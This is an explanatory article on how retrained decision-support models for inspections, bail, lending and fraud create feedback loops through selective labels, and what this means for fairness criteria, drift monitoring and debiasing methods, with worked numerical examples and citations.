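# Feedback loops in retrained decision-support models: how users' decisions create the training labels, and what this does to fairness and debiasing methods

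## How a decision-support model is trained, used and retrained

A decision-support model is a statistical model that helps a person make decisions about cases, such as whether to audit a tax return or which restaurant to inspect first. The model produces a number or a ranking, and an official makes the decision. Public agencies use such models largely because they can examine only a small share of what they oversee. Under the US Clean Water Act, federal and state regulators oversee more than 300,000 facilities and can inspect less than 10 percent of them in a year, according to a Stanford News article (2018) on researchers who used past inspections to predict which facilities would fail the next one.

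Agencies usually retrain their models because businesses open and close and rules change. Retraining means fitting the model again on data that include cases handled while an earlier version was in use. That version's output influenced which cases were chosen. In *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, Chouldechova and Roth (2018) describe a feedback loop as occurring when a model informs decisions that then affect the data collected for later rounds of training. They also observe that the vast majority of computer-science work on fairness up to that point had studied one-shot classification, which has no later rounds of training.

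### An agency that can inspect 5 cases in 100

An agency might be responsible for 2,000 business premises and have enough inspectors to visit 100 of them a year. Every winter it would retrain its model on what the inspectors found.

Before a visit, the agency knows some facts about each premises, such as the type of business, its age and the result of its last inspection. These facts are the features. After the visit, the inspector records whether there was a violation, and this record (1 for yes, 0 for no) is the label. Training means searching for a formula that turns the features of past cases into numbers close to their labels.

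Chicago's public health department has used a model of this kind since 2015, and the city published its code and training data. Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic (2019) analysed it in *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model*. The model has 16 features, and its label is whether an inspector cited the restaurant for at least one of 14 "critical" violations, which pose an immediate health hazard. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. A critical violation at the previous inspection has a weight of 0.427, which multiplies the modelled odds of a new citation by about 1.5.

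The model outputs a number called the risk score. Ideally, a score of 0.2 means that 20 of every 100 cases with the same features would get the label 1. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, compares this ideal score to a lookup table that lists, for every combination of features, how often the outcome occurs.

To turn scores into decisions, the agency needs a threshold, a score above which it acts. In decision theory, the threshold depends on how bad a wasted visit is compared with a missed violation, and it is one half if they are equally bad. But the agency can make only 100 visits, so it ranks all 2,000 premises and visits the top 100, which makes the threshold the score of the hundredth. *Bridging the gap*, a review of public-sector models by Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, describes this rule as a reflection of limited staff and money.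 Chicago, by contrast, inspects all its restaurants, and the director of food protection uses the scores, alongside other knowledge, only to decide the order.

### What a test set measures

A flexible enough formula can memorise the labels of old cases and then do badly on new ones. Developers therefore fit the model on some of the labelled cases (the training set) and check it on the rest (the test set). Chicago trained its model on 17,075 inspections from September 2011 to April 2014 and tested it on 1,637 from September and October 2014. The city simulated a new schedule for the test inspections, with the highest scores first. Inspectors would have reached restaurants with critical violations about 7.4 days earlier on average, and 69% of those restaurants fell in the first half of the schedule.

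A figure like that can be expected to hold next year if the new cases come from the same process as the test cases. Let P be this process, which produces pairs of features and labels, and suppose each wrong prediction incurs a penalty. The agency wants to know the model's average penalty over an endless stream of new cases from P. Nobody can compute this, but the average over the test set is an unbiased estimate of it, because the test cases are independent draws from P and were not used to fit the model.

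Now suppose next year's cases come from a different process, Q. The test average still estimates the penalty under P. To conclude anything about Q, we need an assumption about how the two processes are related, as the textbook section *Generalization* points out.

P covers the labels as well as the cases. In Chicago, citation rates for critical violations rose after 2015 both in routine inspections and in those prompted by complaints. If the model had been catching problems earlier, inspectors responding to complaints should have found fewer of them. Kannan and colleagues suggested that either the mix of restaurants had changed, which would change the cases, or better-trained inspectors had become stricter, which would change the label given to the same kitchen. Either change would make a test set from autumn 2014 a poor guide to later years, and the researchers could not tell whether the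 model had helped.

An estimate based on past records can also be too low. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) worked with researchers on a model to find severe hazardous-waste violations, using records that covered only about 2% of sites, which were far from a random sample. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment* reports an estimate that targeting by the model would raise the hit rate, the share of inspections that find a violation, by 46%. The researchers did not know whether that estimate applied to the other sites, so they ran a national field test comparing the model's targets with the EPA's own, and the model raised the hit rate by 79%. (The E&E Lab, the University of Chicago group involved, gives the result as 82% more violations detected, and reports that the EPA now uses the model to inform site selection nationwide.) Some of the difference between the estimate and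 the test result may be chance, but the researchers could find out that the estimate was too low only after newly chosen sites were inspected.

### True, recorded and predicted violations

Whether a business breaks the rules, whether an inspector has written it up, and whether its score is above the threshold are three separate facts. People often confuse them, partly because all three are called "violations" in conversation.

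Suppose 150 of the 2,000 premises are in violation. The 100 visits reach 50 of those, but the inspectors overlook one violation in five, so the agency records 40. The detection rate, meaning the share of true violations that are recorded, is 40 out of 150, or about 27%. The 1,900 premises that nobody visited have no label, which is different from having the label 0, although a badly designed database will store both as "no violation on file".

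Chicago's data suggest how much recorded violations might differ from true ones. The department sorted its inspectors into six groups. In the training data, inspectors in one group cited 40.6% of the restaurants they visited, while those in another cited 2.4%. The first group may have visited much dirtier kitchens, or it may have been stricter. Kannan and colleagues could not separate the two explanations with public data, though they point to a study of 167,574 restaurant inspections in Tennessee that found large differences among 190 inspectors. *Beyond Ads* (2021), a paper on algorithms in law and public policy, reports similar variation between inspectors in occupational safety, mining, nursing-home and nuclear inspections.

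This matters for the Chicago scores because one input is which group last inspected the restaurant. If it was the group that appears strictest, the model multiplies its predicted odds of a citation by about 4.7, even if the restaurant passed. All 99 restaurants in the test set with that history were among the first 234 visits in the simulated schedule.

Criminal justice data has the same gap between what happens and what is recorded. Chouldechova and Roth point out that models meant to predict reoffending learn from data on who is arrested, since nobody has data on who commits crimes. For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support in High-Stakes Public Sector*, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) interviewed 27 people who build or manage such systems in five OECD countries. One, a modeller in a justice ministry, knew that the ministry was using conviction as a stand-in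 for offending, and left race out of the model partly for that reason.

### Fairness criteria and debiasing methods

Agencies also want to know whether a model treats groups of people differently. Suppose the 2,000 premises fall into two groups of 1,000, divided by part of the city or by the owner's ethnicity. Suppose also, for now, that somebody knows the true state of every premises.

| | Group A | Group B |
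|---|---|---|
| Selected, in violation | 30 | 20 |
| Selected, compliant | 30 | 20 |
| Not selected, in violation | 70 | 30 |
| Not selected, compliant | 870 | 930 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Demographic parity requires the agency to select the same share of each group. Here it selects 6% of group A and 4% of group B, so it does not satisfy demographic parity. The criterion does not depend on true violations, so an agency could meet it by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other.

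Equalized odds comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, and it does depend on the true outcome. Formally, the prediction must be independent of group membership once the outcome is fixed. With a yes-or-no outcome this comes down to two equalities. The true positive rate, the share of violators whom the agency selects, must match across groups; in the table it is 30% in A and 40% in B. The false positive rate, the share of compliant businesses that the agency selects, must match as well, and it is 3.3% in A and 2.1% in B. (Hardt and colleagues mostly have loans and college places in mind, where a positive prediction is good news. Here it means an inspector at the door, so the false positives are the ones with a grievance.)

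The equal predictive values criterion compares the share of selected businesses in each group that were in violation. This share is 50% in both groups, so the model appears fair by this measure. The full version also requires equal violation rates among the unselected businesses. The results in the table don't meet this requirement, since 7.4% of unselected businesses in A are in violation, compared with 3.1% in B.

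Calibration concerns the score, not the yes-or-no selection. A score is calibrated by group if, among the cases in each group with a score of 0.3, 30% are in violation, and likewise for every other value. The table doesn't include scores, but it does constrain the average of a calibrated score. That average would have to be 0.5 among selected cases in both groups, and among unselected cases 0.074 in A and 0.031 in B.

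No amount of tuning will normally satisfy all of these at once. Let p be a group's true violation rate, and TPR and FPR its true and false positive rates. The share of selected cases that are in violation is then

TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)).

If p differs between groups while TPR and FPR are the same, the share of visits that find a violation also differs, unless the model makes no false positives or catches no violations. With a TPR of 30% and an FPR of 3% in both groups, inspectors would find violations on about 53% of their visits in group A and about 35% in group B, only because violations are twice as common in A.

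Methods for reducing such disparities are called debiasing methods. A survey by Pessach and Shmueli (2020) sorts them by the point at which they intervene.

Pre-processing methods change the training data before anyone fits a model. A developer might alter some labels near the decision boundary, give some cases more weight, or transform the features until the two groups look alike.

In-processing methods add a constraint or a penalty to the model's training. For example, the penalty can grow with the statistical dependence between predictions and group membership. The developer accepts some loss of accuracy in return.

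Post-processing methods leave the trained model unchanged and adjust the thresholds applied to its scores, usually setting a separate one for each group. Hardt and colleagues showed how to compute the best such adjustment for equalized odds using only the joint distribution of score, group and outcome. Critics object that this adjustment holds members of different groups to openly different standards.

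A real agency cannot fill in the table above, because it has only the violations recorded at the 100 premises it selected. Veale and colleagues add that most research on statistical fairness has implicitly assumed stationarity, meaning that the process producing cases and labels stays the same across training, use and retraining.

### From this year's visits to next year's training data

In January the agency scores all 2,000 premises with the model and gives its inspectors a list of the highest-scoring ones. An inspector works down the list, skips a bakery she knows to be well run, and adds a garage that nobody has visited for years. Each visit produces one row of data, with the features of the premises and the label she writes down. In December the agency adds the year's 100 rows to its training set and fits the model again. The new rows include the garage but not the bakery because of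 her choices, and the garage's label, 1 or 0, depends on what she noticed and how she judged it.

The Chicago model also uses the result of the last inspection, and the group of the inspector who carried it out, as features. A citation this year is therefore a label in one round of training and an input to the score in the next.

An agency can also collect some of its labels by selecting cases at random. The US tax authority audits a random sample of roughly 15,000 returns a year for research, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), and keeps these audits separate from the operational ones, which aim to recover tax. When an agency has only operational cases, the people who act on the model's scores also supply its training data. Veale and colleagues found this among tax auditors, whom they call "both decision arbiter and data collector". The auditors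 use a model's output in their fraud investigations, and the fraud they uncover becomes training data for later models.

A police modeller in the same interviews described one full cycle. The force had hardly any reports of human trafficking until somebody in intelligence got a tip-off and looked into car washes, which the force had not investigated much before. Cases at car washes then went into the records. When the modeller next tried to predict trafficking, only car washes came out as very high risk. The modeller said, "This kind of loop is hard to explain to those higher up."

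## What stationarity means and five ways that using a model breaks it

In the car-wash case, a tip-off changed where officers looked, and a model that rated only car washes as high risk could then have kept them looking there. After either change, new records come from a different process than the force's training data did. The process is stationary if no such change happens.

### Stationary, independent and representative data

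An agency's records, listed in the order they arrive, are stationary if every run of consecutive records has the same joint distribution as any run of the same length that starts later. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes*, give this definition and add that stationarity does not imply independence. Informally, if the dates were removed from one year's records, nobody could do better than guess which year they came from.

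Stationarity is different from independence. A restaurant cited last year is more likely to be cited this year, so its two records are dependent, but the sequence can still be stationary if that link is equally strong every year. If an agency draws premises at random from a city where the violation rate rises by one percentage point a year, its records can be independent, but they are not stationary. The model's expected error then depends on when it is measured, so there is no single error rate to report.

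The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) treats dependent data and a changed distribution as the two ways the usual assumption behind test sets can fail. Its example of a feedback loop is network traffic. Past data can predict congestion on a link, but the prediction is no longer valid once operators reroute traffic because of it.

Stationarity is also different from representativeness. If inspectors visit only the city centre, their records are a biased sample of the city, but they can still be stationary if the bias is the same every year. A test set drawn from those records can then reliably estimate a model's performance on next year's city-centre visits, but not its performance in the suburbs. Records can also start out unbiased and fail to be stationary. This happens when an agency inspects a random sample of sites in its first year, trains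 a model on the results, and from then on visits only the sites the model ranks highest, because the second year's records come from a different selection of sites.

### A training record as a product of four parts

Let x be the features of a case and d the decision, with d = 1 if the agency checks it. Let y be the true state (1 for a violation) and r what the inspector writes down. The probability of any combination is

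P(x, d, y, r) = P(x) × P(d | x) × P(y | x, d) × P(r | x, d, y),

where the vertical bar means "given". The four parts describe which cases arise, which ones the agency checks, what happens given that decision, and what goes on file. With d = 1, the second part is the labelling probability. The equation is just the chain rule of probability and holds for any process, so it proves nothing, but it is a good checklist.

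Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, separate much the same ingredients in a causal diagram of how labels arise. They distinguish the outcome that decision-makers care about from its recorded proxy, and a decision can affect both. Their diagram also includes what the human knows and the model does not, which complicates the third part of the product. The inspector who skipped the well-run bakery used knowledge that was not in x. If inspectors do this often, the bakeries they visit will be worse than unvisited bakeries with identical features, even though the visits have not changed any of the kitchens.

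Each of the four parts can depend on the calendar year, the model in use, both, or neither. Stationarity requires all four to stay fixed. The model in use can change one or more of them through the five routes below.

### The five routes

Suppose 200 of the agency's 2,000 premises are takeaways and 20 of those are in violation. An inspector notices four violations in five, so 8% of visits to takeaways produce the label 1. Before it had a model, the agency visited ten takeaways a year, chosen at random. (All of these numbers are invented.)

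**Selection.** The model ranks takeaways high, so the agency now visits 60 of them a year instead of 10, and P(d | x) rises from 5% to 30%. Still, 8% of visits find a violation, but the expected number of recorded takeaway violations rises from 0.8 to 4.8 a year. A model of the rate per visit can remain accurate, but a model trained on raw counts will rate takeaways as six times worse than before. The agency also has to take the extra 50 visits from other premises, so it learns less about those.

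**Detection.** The agency sends two inspectors, on separate days, to each takeaway it selects, rather than visiting more takeaways. If the inspectors err independently, both miss a violation one time in 25. The detection rate at these premises rises from 80% to 96% and the recorded rate from 8% to 9.6%, although the kitchens have not changed. Only P(r | x, d, y) has changed. (If d counted visits instead of recording yes or no, the change would appear in the second part, because selection and detection effects both come from reallocating inspections.) The effect is larger where officials miss most offences. If one patrol has a 10% chance of noticing an offence, two patrols catch 19% of offences and ten catch 65%.

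**Judgement.** The inspector sees the score on her tablet, and she cites a borderline kitchen when its score is high. If 5% of compliant takeaways are cited this way, the recorded rate is 12.5%. This changes P(r | x, d, y), as extra attention did, but it makes the records less accurate instead of more accurate. Hospitals can have the same problem. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, discuss a model that predicts which patients will need readmission within 30 days. Hospital staff decide whom to readmit, and they may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient with a high score.

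**Intervention.** A month before the visits, the agency writes to the takeaways on its list, and half of those in violation fix the problem. Now 5% are in violation when the inspector arrives, and she records 4%. P(y | x, d) has changed, and the new labels are as accurate as the old ones. An intervention can also make the predicted outcome more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) contrasts a readmission score that prompts a follow-up appointment, which prevents the readmission, with a mortality score that leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment.

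**Response.** Owners work out that takeaways attract inspectors, and ten of the 20 violators re-register as cafés. Of the 190 remaining takeaways, ten are in violation, and the recorded rate falls to 4.2%. P(x) changes because there are fewer takeaways. The relation between features and violations also changes, because some "cafés" are now former takeaways with dirty kitchens. Both changes happen because owners reacted to the rule, without the agency taking any action on these ten businesses.

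Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, simulated this last route using more than 500,000 real bank account applications. They added two artificial features that made fraud easy to spot in one group during training but were useless afterwards, as if fraudsters had adapted. The models relied on these features and made too little use of other patterns in the data that still worked. Once the features became useless, the models therefore performed worse than models trained without them.

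### Outside drift and historical bias

The recorded rate at takeaways could also fall to 4% without a model, for instance if the city paid for new refrigerators. A change in the law or a new type of fraud is the same kind of event, in which one of the four parts depends on the calendar year. Fybish and Susnjak use the common terms, "exogenous" for these shifts and "endogenous" for shifts that the model causes. An ageing population is an exogenous shift for a hospital's model, while a triage model that changes which patients turn up causes an endogenous one. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) instead uses "exogenous" for a change in the variables at the start of a causal chain and "endogenous" for a change in how one variable affects another. A new law that redefined a violation would be endogenous in that sense, regardless of who passed it or why.

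Both kinds of shift usually occur together, as *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) argues, and the paper proposes a framework that covers both. Much of the earlier work on distribution shift left feedback out. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world shifts, includes only data that do not depend on the model, so success on it is evidence only that a method handles outside drift.

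The difference between the two is whether this year's records would have changed if the agency had used another model, or none. They would have changed if the letters caused the fall, but not if refrigerators did.

Historical bias can exist in data that are stationary. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for data that accurately describe a world shaped by past unfairness. If banks refused renovation loans in one district for decades, its kitchens may really be in worse repair. Records showing this are correct and may well be stationary. People also use "historical bias" loosely for old files that over-represent heavily policed areas, but that is a problem of representation or measurement, which can also stay constant for years.

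A model can add to historical bias, though. If fines from heavy inspection of that district leave owners unable to afford repairs, the kitchens get worse, and a later model will learn the difference even from accurate data.

### Why a drift monitor can miss a loop

A drift monitor compares recent data with data from a reference period and raises an alarm when they differ too much. It might track the features, the model's error rate, or both. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) points out that standard monitors cannot distinguish drift caused by the model from other drift, so the agency would get the same alarm for the letters as for the refrigerators.

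A bank might also get no warning that its model is wrongly flagging more people. When it blocks an application because the model flagged it, it never finds out whether the applicant was a fraudster. Pombal and colleagues say it is common practice to label such cases as fraud when training the next model. They simulated four rounds of this, each time setting the threshold so that the model flagged 5% of applicants labelled legitimate in the validation data. The share of truly legitimate older applicants who were flagged rose from about 8% to about 30%. The bank's own measure of wrongly flagged applicants would have stayed at the 5% target throughout, because those it had wrongly blocked were recorded as fraudsters.

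Interventions also distort monitoring. In the readmission example, clinicians tend to give high-scoring patients a follow-up appointment. Some of those patients then stay well and look like false alarms, so the model seems worse at identifying high-risk patients than it is. Feng and colleagues simulated a sudden loss of accuracy in twelve scenarios and compared several monitors. The naive monitor, which did not adjust for the effect of treatment, detected the change fastest when it affected all patients, partly because its performance estimates had already dropped when the model went into use. In some other scenarios it was among the slowest.

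Comparisons over time cannot detect a feedback loop once it has stabilized. Retraining may eventually return the same model, which then sends inspectors to the same places and produces the same kind of records. Those records are stationary again, but they still reflect the model's influence. A similar problem arises if the monitor's reference period begins after the model went live. A monitor that shows no change is therefore poor evidence that there is no feedback.

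To find out whether predictions change the data, somebody has to vary the predictions on purpose. Gower-Winter and colleagues do it by imposing an alternating pattern of predictions on incoming cases and looking for a response in the cases that follow. In their simulations, the rate of false detections was between 0% and 20%. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, assign predictions at random and compare the outcomes of the two groups. They also estimate the minimum number of cases per group. At the usual 5% significance level it is

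3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2g²),

where s is the sum of the two outcome rates and g is the gap between them.

For takeaways with recorded rates of 8% without a letter and 4% with one, this gives 271 per group, or 542 inspections. The agency makes 100 a year, so it would need more than five years. Even with 542 inspections, it would miss the effect about half the time, because the expected result falls exactly on the threshold for significance, and halving the violation rate is a large effect. An agency of this size could therefore run a feedback loop for years without being able to prove it from its own data.

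### How the routes compare with published classifications

Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on feedback in automated decisions. They describe decision-making as a chain of steps and classify loops by the step the decision feeds back into.

| Loop in Pagan and colleagues | What the decision changes | Example | Nearest route above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the process | Non-native speakers give up on a speech recogniser that misunderstands them | Response, when people withdraw |
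| Individual | A person's real characteristics | Recommended news articles shift a reader's opinions | Intervention or response |
| Feature | Measured characteristics only | A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score | Response, if deliberate |
| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender sees repayment only from people it lent to | Selection |
| Outcome | The outcome, before anyone observes it | A higher interest rate makes default likelier | Intervention; also detection and judgement, at a stretch |

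A loop is called adversarial when people react strategically. Owners who clean their kitchens because inspectors are coming would be in an adversarial individual loop, and owners who merely re-register would be in an adversarial feature loop.

The fit is poorest in the last row because Pagan and colleagues use one variable for both the outcome and the label on file. Their outcome loop therefore includes both a kitchen that became cleaner and a citation that the inspector would not have written without seeing the score. These cases are very different for anyone repairing the data, since the label is true in the first and false in the second.

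Their feature loop, however, includes a case that the five routes leave out, in which a citation becomes an input to the next score, as in Chicago. This changes P(x), one of the four parts of the product.

Feedback loops can make data better or worse. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system with 1,000 users in two groups. In one run, a sampling loop shrank one group from 504 users to 89. In another, the system at first underestimated one group's interests, and a feature loop corrected the error as better information came in. These results follow from each simulation's assumptions, so they show that such outcomes are possible but not how common they are.

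*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) offers a broader concept, "model-induced distribution shift", for changes in data that earlier models cause and later models inherit. The concept covers performative prediction, where predictions influence outcomes and future labels, and disparity amplification, where groups leave when a model serves them badly, much as in the sampling loop. It also covers model collapse, which concerns generative models trained on the output of other generative models and has no counterpart among the five routes. The paper classes sampling and annotation as "enablers" of a shift, not as shifts. Selection and judgement would probably count as enablers too, although either can make an agency's records non-stationary.

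### Three hard cases

Deploying a model that is trained once and never updated can still break stationarity, because owners can adapt to it and letters can change outcomes. Its accuracy may suffer as a result. But it can't create a feedback loop through the training data, because it is never retrained. Pagan and colleagues likewise say that changed outcomes form a loop only if somebody reuses them, for example in retraining or validation. They would still find a feature loop if the model used the last inspection result as an input, because a high score could lead to a visit, the visit to a citation, and the citation to another high score.

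*A model whose users ignore it.* The agency retrains every December, but its inspectors ignore the list and go where they always went. None of the four parts depends on the model, so there is no feedback loop through the model, however often the agency retrains. Pagan and colleagues call this an "open-loop system with memory". The inspectors' habits may still badly skew the records, and inspectors who keep returning to wherever they last found something create a feedback loop without any model. It is hard to tell from the files whether inspectors ignore the list. Experienced inspectors may visit most of the premises on it without using it, because they noticed the same warning signs. Others may plan their own routes but look up the score before writing a report, which is enough to affect the labels.

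Suppose an agency retrains only on citizens' complaints, and the label is whether anyone complained about the premises that year. The agency's visits do not decide which premises get a label, so they cannot create a loop through selection. If people complain for reasons unrelated to the visits, there is no loop, even if some neighbourhoods complain far more than others and the model learns to prioritise them. But visits may well affect complaints. A visit can lead the owner to fix the kitchen, so that fewer customers fall ill. Residents who often see inspectors may learn where to complain, while residents who never see one may stop bothering. If the label is instead what the inspector found when following up a complaint, the model's score may also influence the label, because she may have seen it before deciding what to write.

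## Selective labels: learning only from the cases someone chose to check

An agency that retrains only on its own visits gains labels for 100 premises a year and none for the other 1,900. These are selective labels, which exist only for cases someone decided to check, release or accept. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem and used bail as an example. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. A model that predicts who will fail to appear in court can learn only from defendants whom judges released, because a jailed defendant can't fail to appear. Kleinberg and co-authors returned to bail in 2018, and most later papers start from the same example.

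Medical researchers studied a version of this problem much earlier. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting acute heart disease from electrocardiograms, traces it to Begg and Greenes's 1983 work on "verification bias". If doctors give the definitive test only to patients who look ill, accuracy figures from those patients can be wrong for everyone else.

### Release in one case, suspicion in the other

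Judges release the defendants they trust, and only released defendants can show whether they would reoffend, so the missing labels are mostly for people judged to be high risk. With business inspections, the missing labels are mostly for businesses judged to be low risk, because inspectors check the ones they suspect.

| Setting | The label appears when | Labels are missing for |
|---|---|---|
| Bail | a judge releases the defendant | defendants who seem risky |
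| Loans | the lender approves the loan | applicants who seem unlikely to repay |
| New bank accounts | the bank lets the application through | applications that look fraudulent |
| Inspections | an inspector visits | premises that seem safe |
| Child-welfare hotline | a worker screens the call in | calls that seem harmless |
| Medical diagnosis | a doctor orders the test | patients who seem well |

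In the first three rows, the outcome can occur only if the decision goes one way. Nobody can find out whether a jailed defendant would have come to court, so the missing label is a counterfactual outcome. In the last three rows, the true state exists whether or not anyone checks it. An inspector could still visit a bakery that was skipped and obtain the missing label, so the problem is easier to fix in these cases, at least in principle.

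*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) uses the hotline in simulations where the outcome is visible only for calls that a worker screened in. Hiding the other outcomes from training made every method less accurate except a model that predicts the worker's decision, which was unaffected because the agency records every decision.

Missing labels also make it hard to tell whether a model would do better than the people now deciding. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that somebody wants to improve. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which gets around this by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose cases are assigned to judges at random, and the most lenient judge releases 90 defendants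 in 100 while a stricter one releases 70. An evaluator removes the 20 defendants the model rates riskiest from the lenient judge's 90, as if they had been jailed, and counts how many of the remaining 70 failed to appear. All 70 were in fact released, so their outcomes are known and the evaluator can compare the model with the stricter judge. The method can't assess a model that would release people whom even the lenient judge jailed.

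### When the checked cases are enough

Selective labels do no harm to learning if two conditions hold. The first is that officials choose cases using only recorded features, apart from luck. Among premises with identical features, the visited ones are then no better or worse than the rest:

P(y = 1 | x, d = 1) = P(y = 1 | x).

The second is that the labelling probability, P(d = 1 | x), is above zero for every kind of case that occurs. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) calls the pair "conditional missing at random" and "strict overlap". "Strict" means the labelling probability stays above some fixed positive minimum.

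Suppose the agency oversees 400 restaurants, of which 20% are in violation, and 1,600 shops, of which 5% are. In all, 160 of the 2,000 premises break the rules, or 8%. The agency picks 80 restaurants and 20 shops at random, and its inspectors miss nothing. They can expect to find 16 violations in restaurants and one in a shop, so 17% of visits find something. That is a bad estimate of the overall rate, but the rates within each type are right, and the agency can recover the overall rate from them. Each visited restaurant stands for 5 restaurants and each visited shop for 80 shops, which gives

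(16 × 5 + 1 × 80) / 2,000 = 8%.

This is inverse probability weighting, in which each label counts in proportion to one over its labelling probability. It becomes unreliable when that probability is small. If the inspectors happened to find two violations in shops instead of one, the estimate would rise to 12%.

Officers break the first condition when they act on information that isn't in the database. Suppose 100 of the 400 restaurants have filthy windows, which nobody records. Half of those are in violation, compared with 10% of the other 300. An inspector who notices windows makes 60 of her 80 visits to restaurants with filthy ones and finds 32 violations in total. The next model estimates that 40% of restaurants are in violation, when the true rate is 20% and the rate among the restaurants she skipped is 15%.

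The files do not show this. They record 32 restaurants in violation, 48 compliant and 320 unknown, so without further assumptions the true violation rate could be anything from 8% to 88%. Statisticians call this partial identification, meaning that the data only narrow the answer to a range.

In bail decisions, the error probably has the opposite sign. If judges release defendants who make a good impression in court, a released defendant is less risky than a jailed one with the same file, and a model trained on released defendants will underestimate the risk of jailed ones. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring unrecorded factors like this impression leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. The evaluations are misleading because the same judges also decided which cases could be used for testing. The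 paper adds that many existing methods for selective labels assume the records contain everything relevant.

A fixed threshold breaks the second condition. If the agency visits only the 100 highest-scoring cases, the labelling probability is 1 above the cut-off and 0 below it. Officials can produce the same gap without a model. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the second condition is rarely reasonable here, because cases that people find very easy to dismiss never enter the labelled data. Randomising visits among the cases above the cut-off doesn't help either, because the cases below it still have no chance of being labelled. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) makes the same point about randomising among the candidates that pass a filter inside an AI system.

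An agency may find it hard to satisfy both conditions at once. If inspectors follow the list exactly, only recorded features determine which premises they visit, so the first condition holds but the second fails for 1,900 premises. If inspectors use their own judgement, they will visit some low-scoring premises, but for reasons the database doesn't record, so the first condition fails.

Chicago largely avoids the second problem because it uses its scores only to decide the order of its visits. According to Kannan and colleagues, the city visits most food establishments twice a year and the lower-risk ones once a year or every other year, so every establishment eventually gets a label, whatever its score.

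### Three rounds of retraining

Retraining can correct risk scores that are too high, but not ones that are too low. An inspectorate visits a business it has scored too high and discovers the mistake, but it doesn't visit one it has scored too low, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the score.

Suppose the agency's premises come in four kinds, with 500 of each. Every year it visits 50 randomly chosen premises from each of the two kinds with the highest scores. Its inspectors again miss no violations. In December, each visited kind's new score is the share of its visits that found a violation, and the unvisited kinds keep their old scores. The old model overrates garages and badly underrates bakeries. The table shows the expected results.

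| Kind | True rate | Score, year 1 | Found | Score, year 2 | Found | Score, year 3 | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garages | 6% | 24% | 3 of 50 | 6% | no visits | 6% | no visits |
| Restaurants | 20% | 20% | 10 of 50 | 20% | 10 of 50 | 20% | 10 of 50 |
| Butchers | 12% | 12% | no visits | 12% | 6 of 50 | 12% | 6 of 50 |
| Bakeries | 30% | 4% | no visits | 4% | no visits | 4% | no visits |

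One year of visits is enough to correct the garages' score. The bakeries are the worst premises in town, but their score is still 4% after three years. From year 2 the agency finds 16 violations a year, but it would find 25 by visiting restaurants and bakeries.

The agency has no reason to suspect any of this, because its yearly total has risen from 13 to 16 and every score it can check agrees with what the inspectors found. The bakeries would be inspected again only if inspectors found at most one violation in 50 visits to butchers, which has about a 1% chance in any year, and then did just as badly at the garages, which are next in line.

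A low score does this damage only if it falls below the cut-off. If the bakeries had started at 14%, they would have ranked second in year 2, and inspectors would have found the problem. Inspections correct a score that is too high only if the score does not influence what inspectors write down.

In bail and lending, wrongly high risk scores are the errors that stay hidden. When a model overrates the risk of a certain kind of defendant, those defendants stay in jail and have no chance to show that the score was wrong. Wrongly low scores are easier to detect because they lead to releases and missed court dates. The bank that Pombal and colleagues simulated had a worse problem, because it recorded the applicants it blocked as fraudsters, so even its mistakes were labelled as correct decisions. They also tried discarding older training data, as many companies do to save storage and computing.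 This seemed to narrow the gap between the error rate the bank believed it had and the real one, but it widened the disparity between age groups.

### Why a hard cut-off learns badly

In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) studied a lender that gains 1 − c when a borrower repays and loses c when one defaults, so it should lend to anyone whose chance of repaying is at least c. They proved that if the lender's first rule turns away some people who meet that standard, at least one of the rules that then look best on its data is worse than the best rule for the whole population. The data contain nobody from the rejected group, so a rule that always rejects the group looks just as successful as one that doesn't. A learning method may still choose a better rule, but these data can't show that it is better.

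To see how much harm this might do, Kilbertus and colleagues simulated a new bank using the distribution of US credit scores, with c = 0.7. The bank began by lending to everyone above a starting score. It fitted a logistic regression to the repayments and then lent to anyone whose predicted chance of repaying was above 70%. Even with 10,000 scores drawn for each starting threshold, thresholds of 650 or higher led to practically useless rules, and more data would not have helped. Lower thresholds could produce rules close to the best possible one.

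Another theorem covers repeated retraining. An update is "non-exploring" if the new rule accepts nobody the old rule would have rejected. If a lender starts out too strict and all its updates are non-exploring, it never reaches the best rule. The theorem also covers updates that are non-exploring only with high probability, though the guarantee of failure is then correspondingly weaker. Many common algorithms change a decision rule only when it makes errors on the training data. A lender so cautious that all its borrowers repay sees no errors, so these algorithms would not relax its rule.

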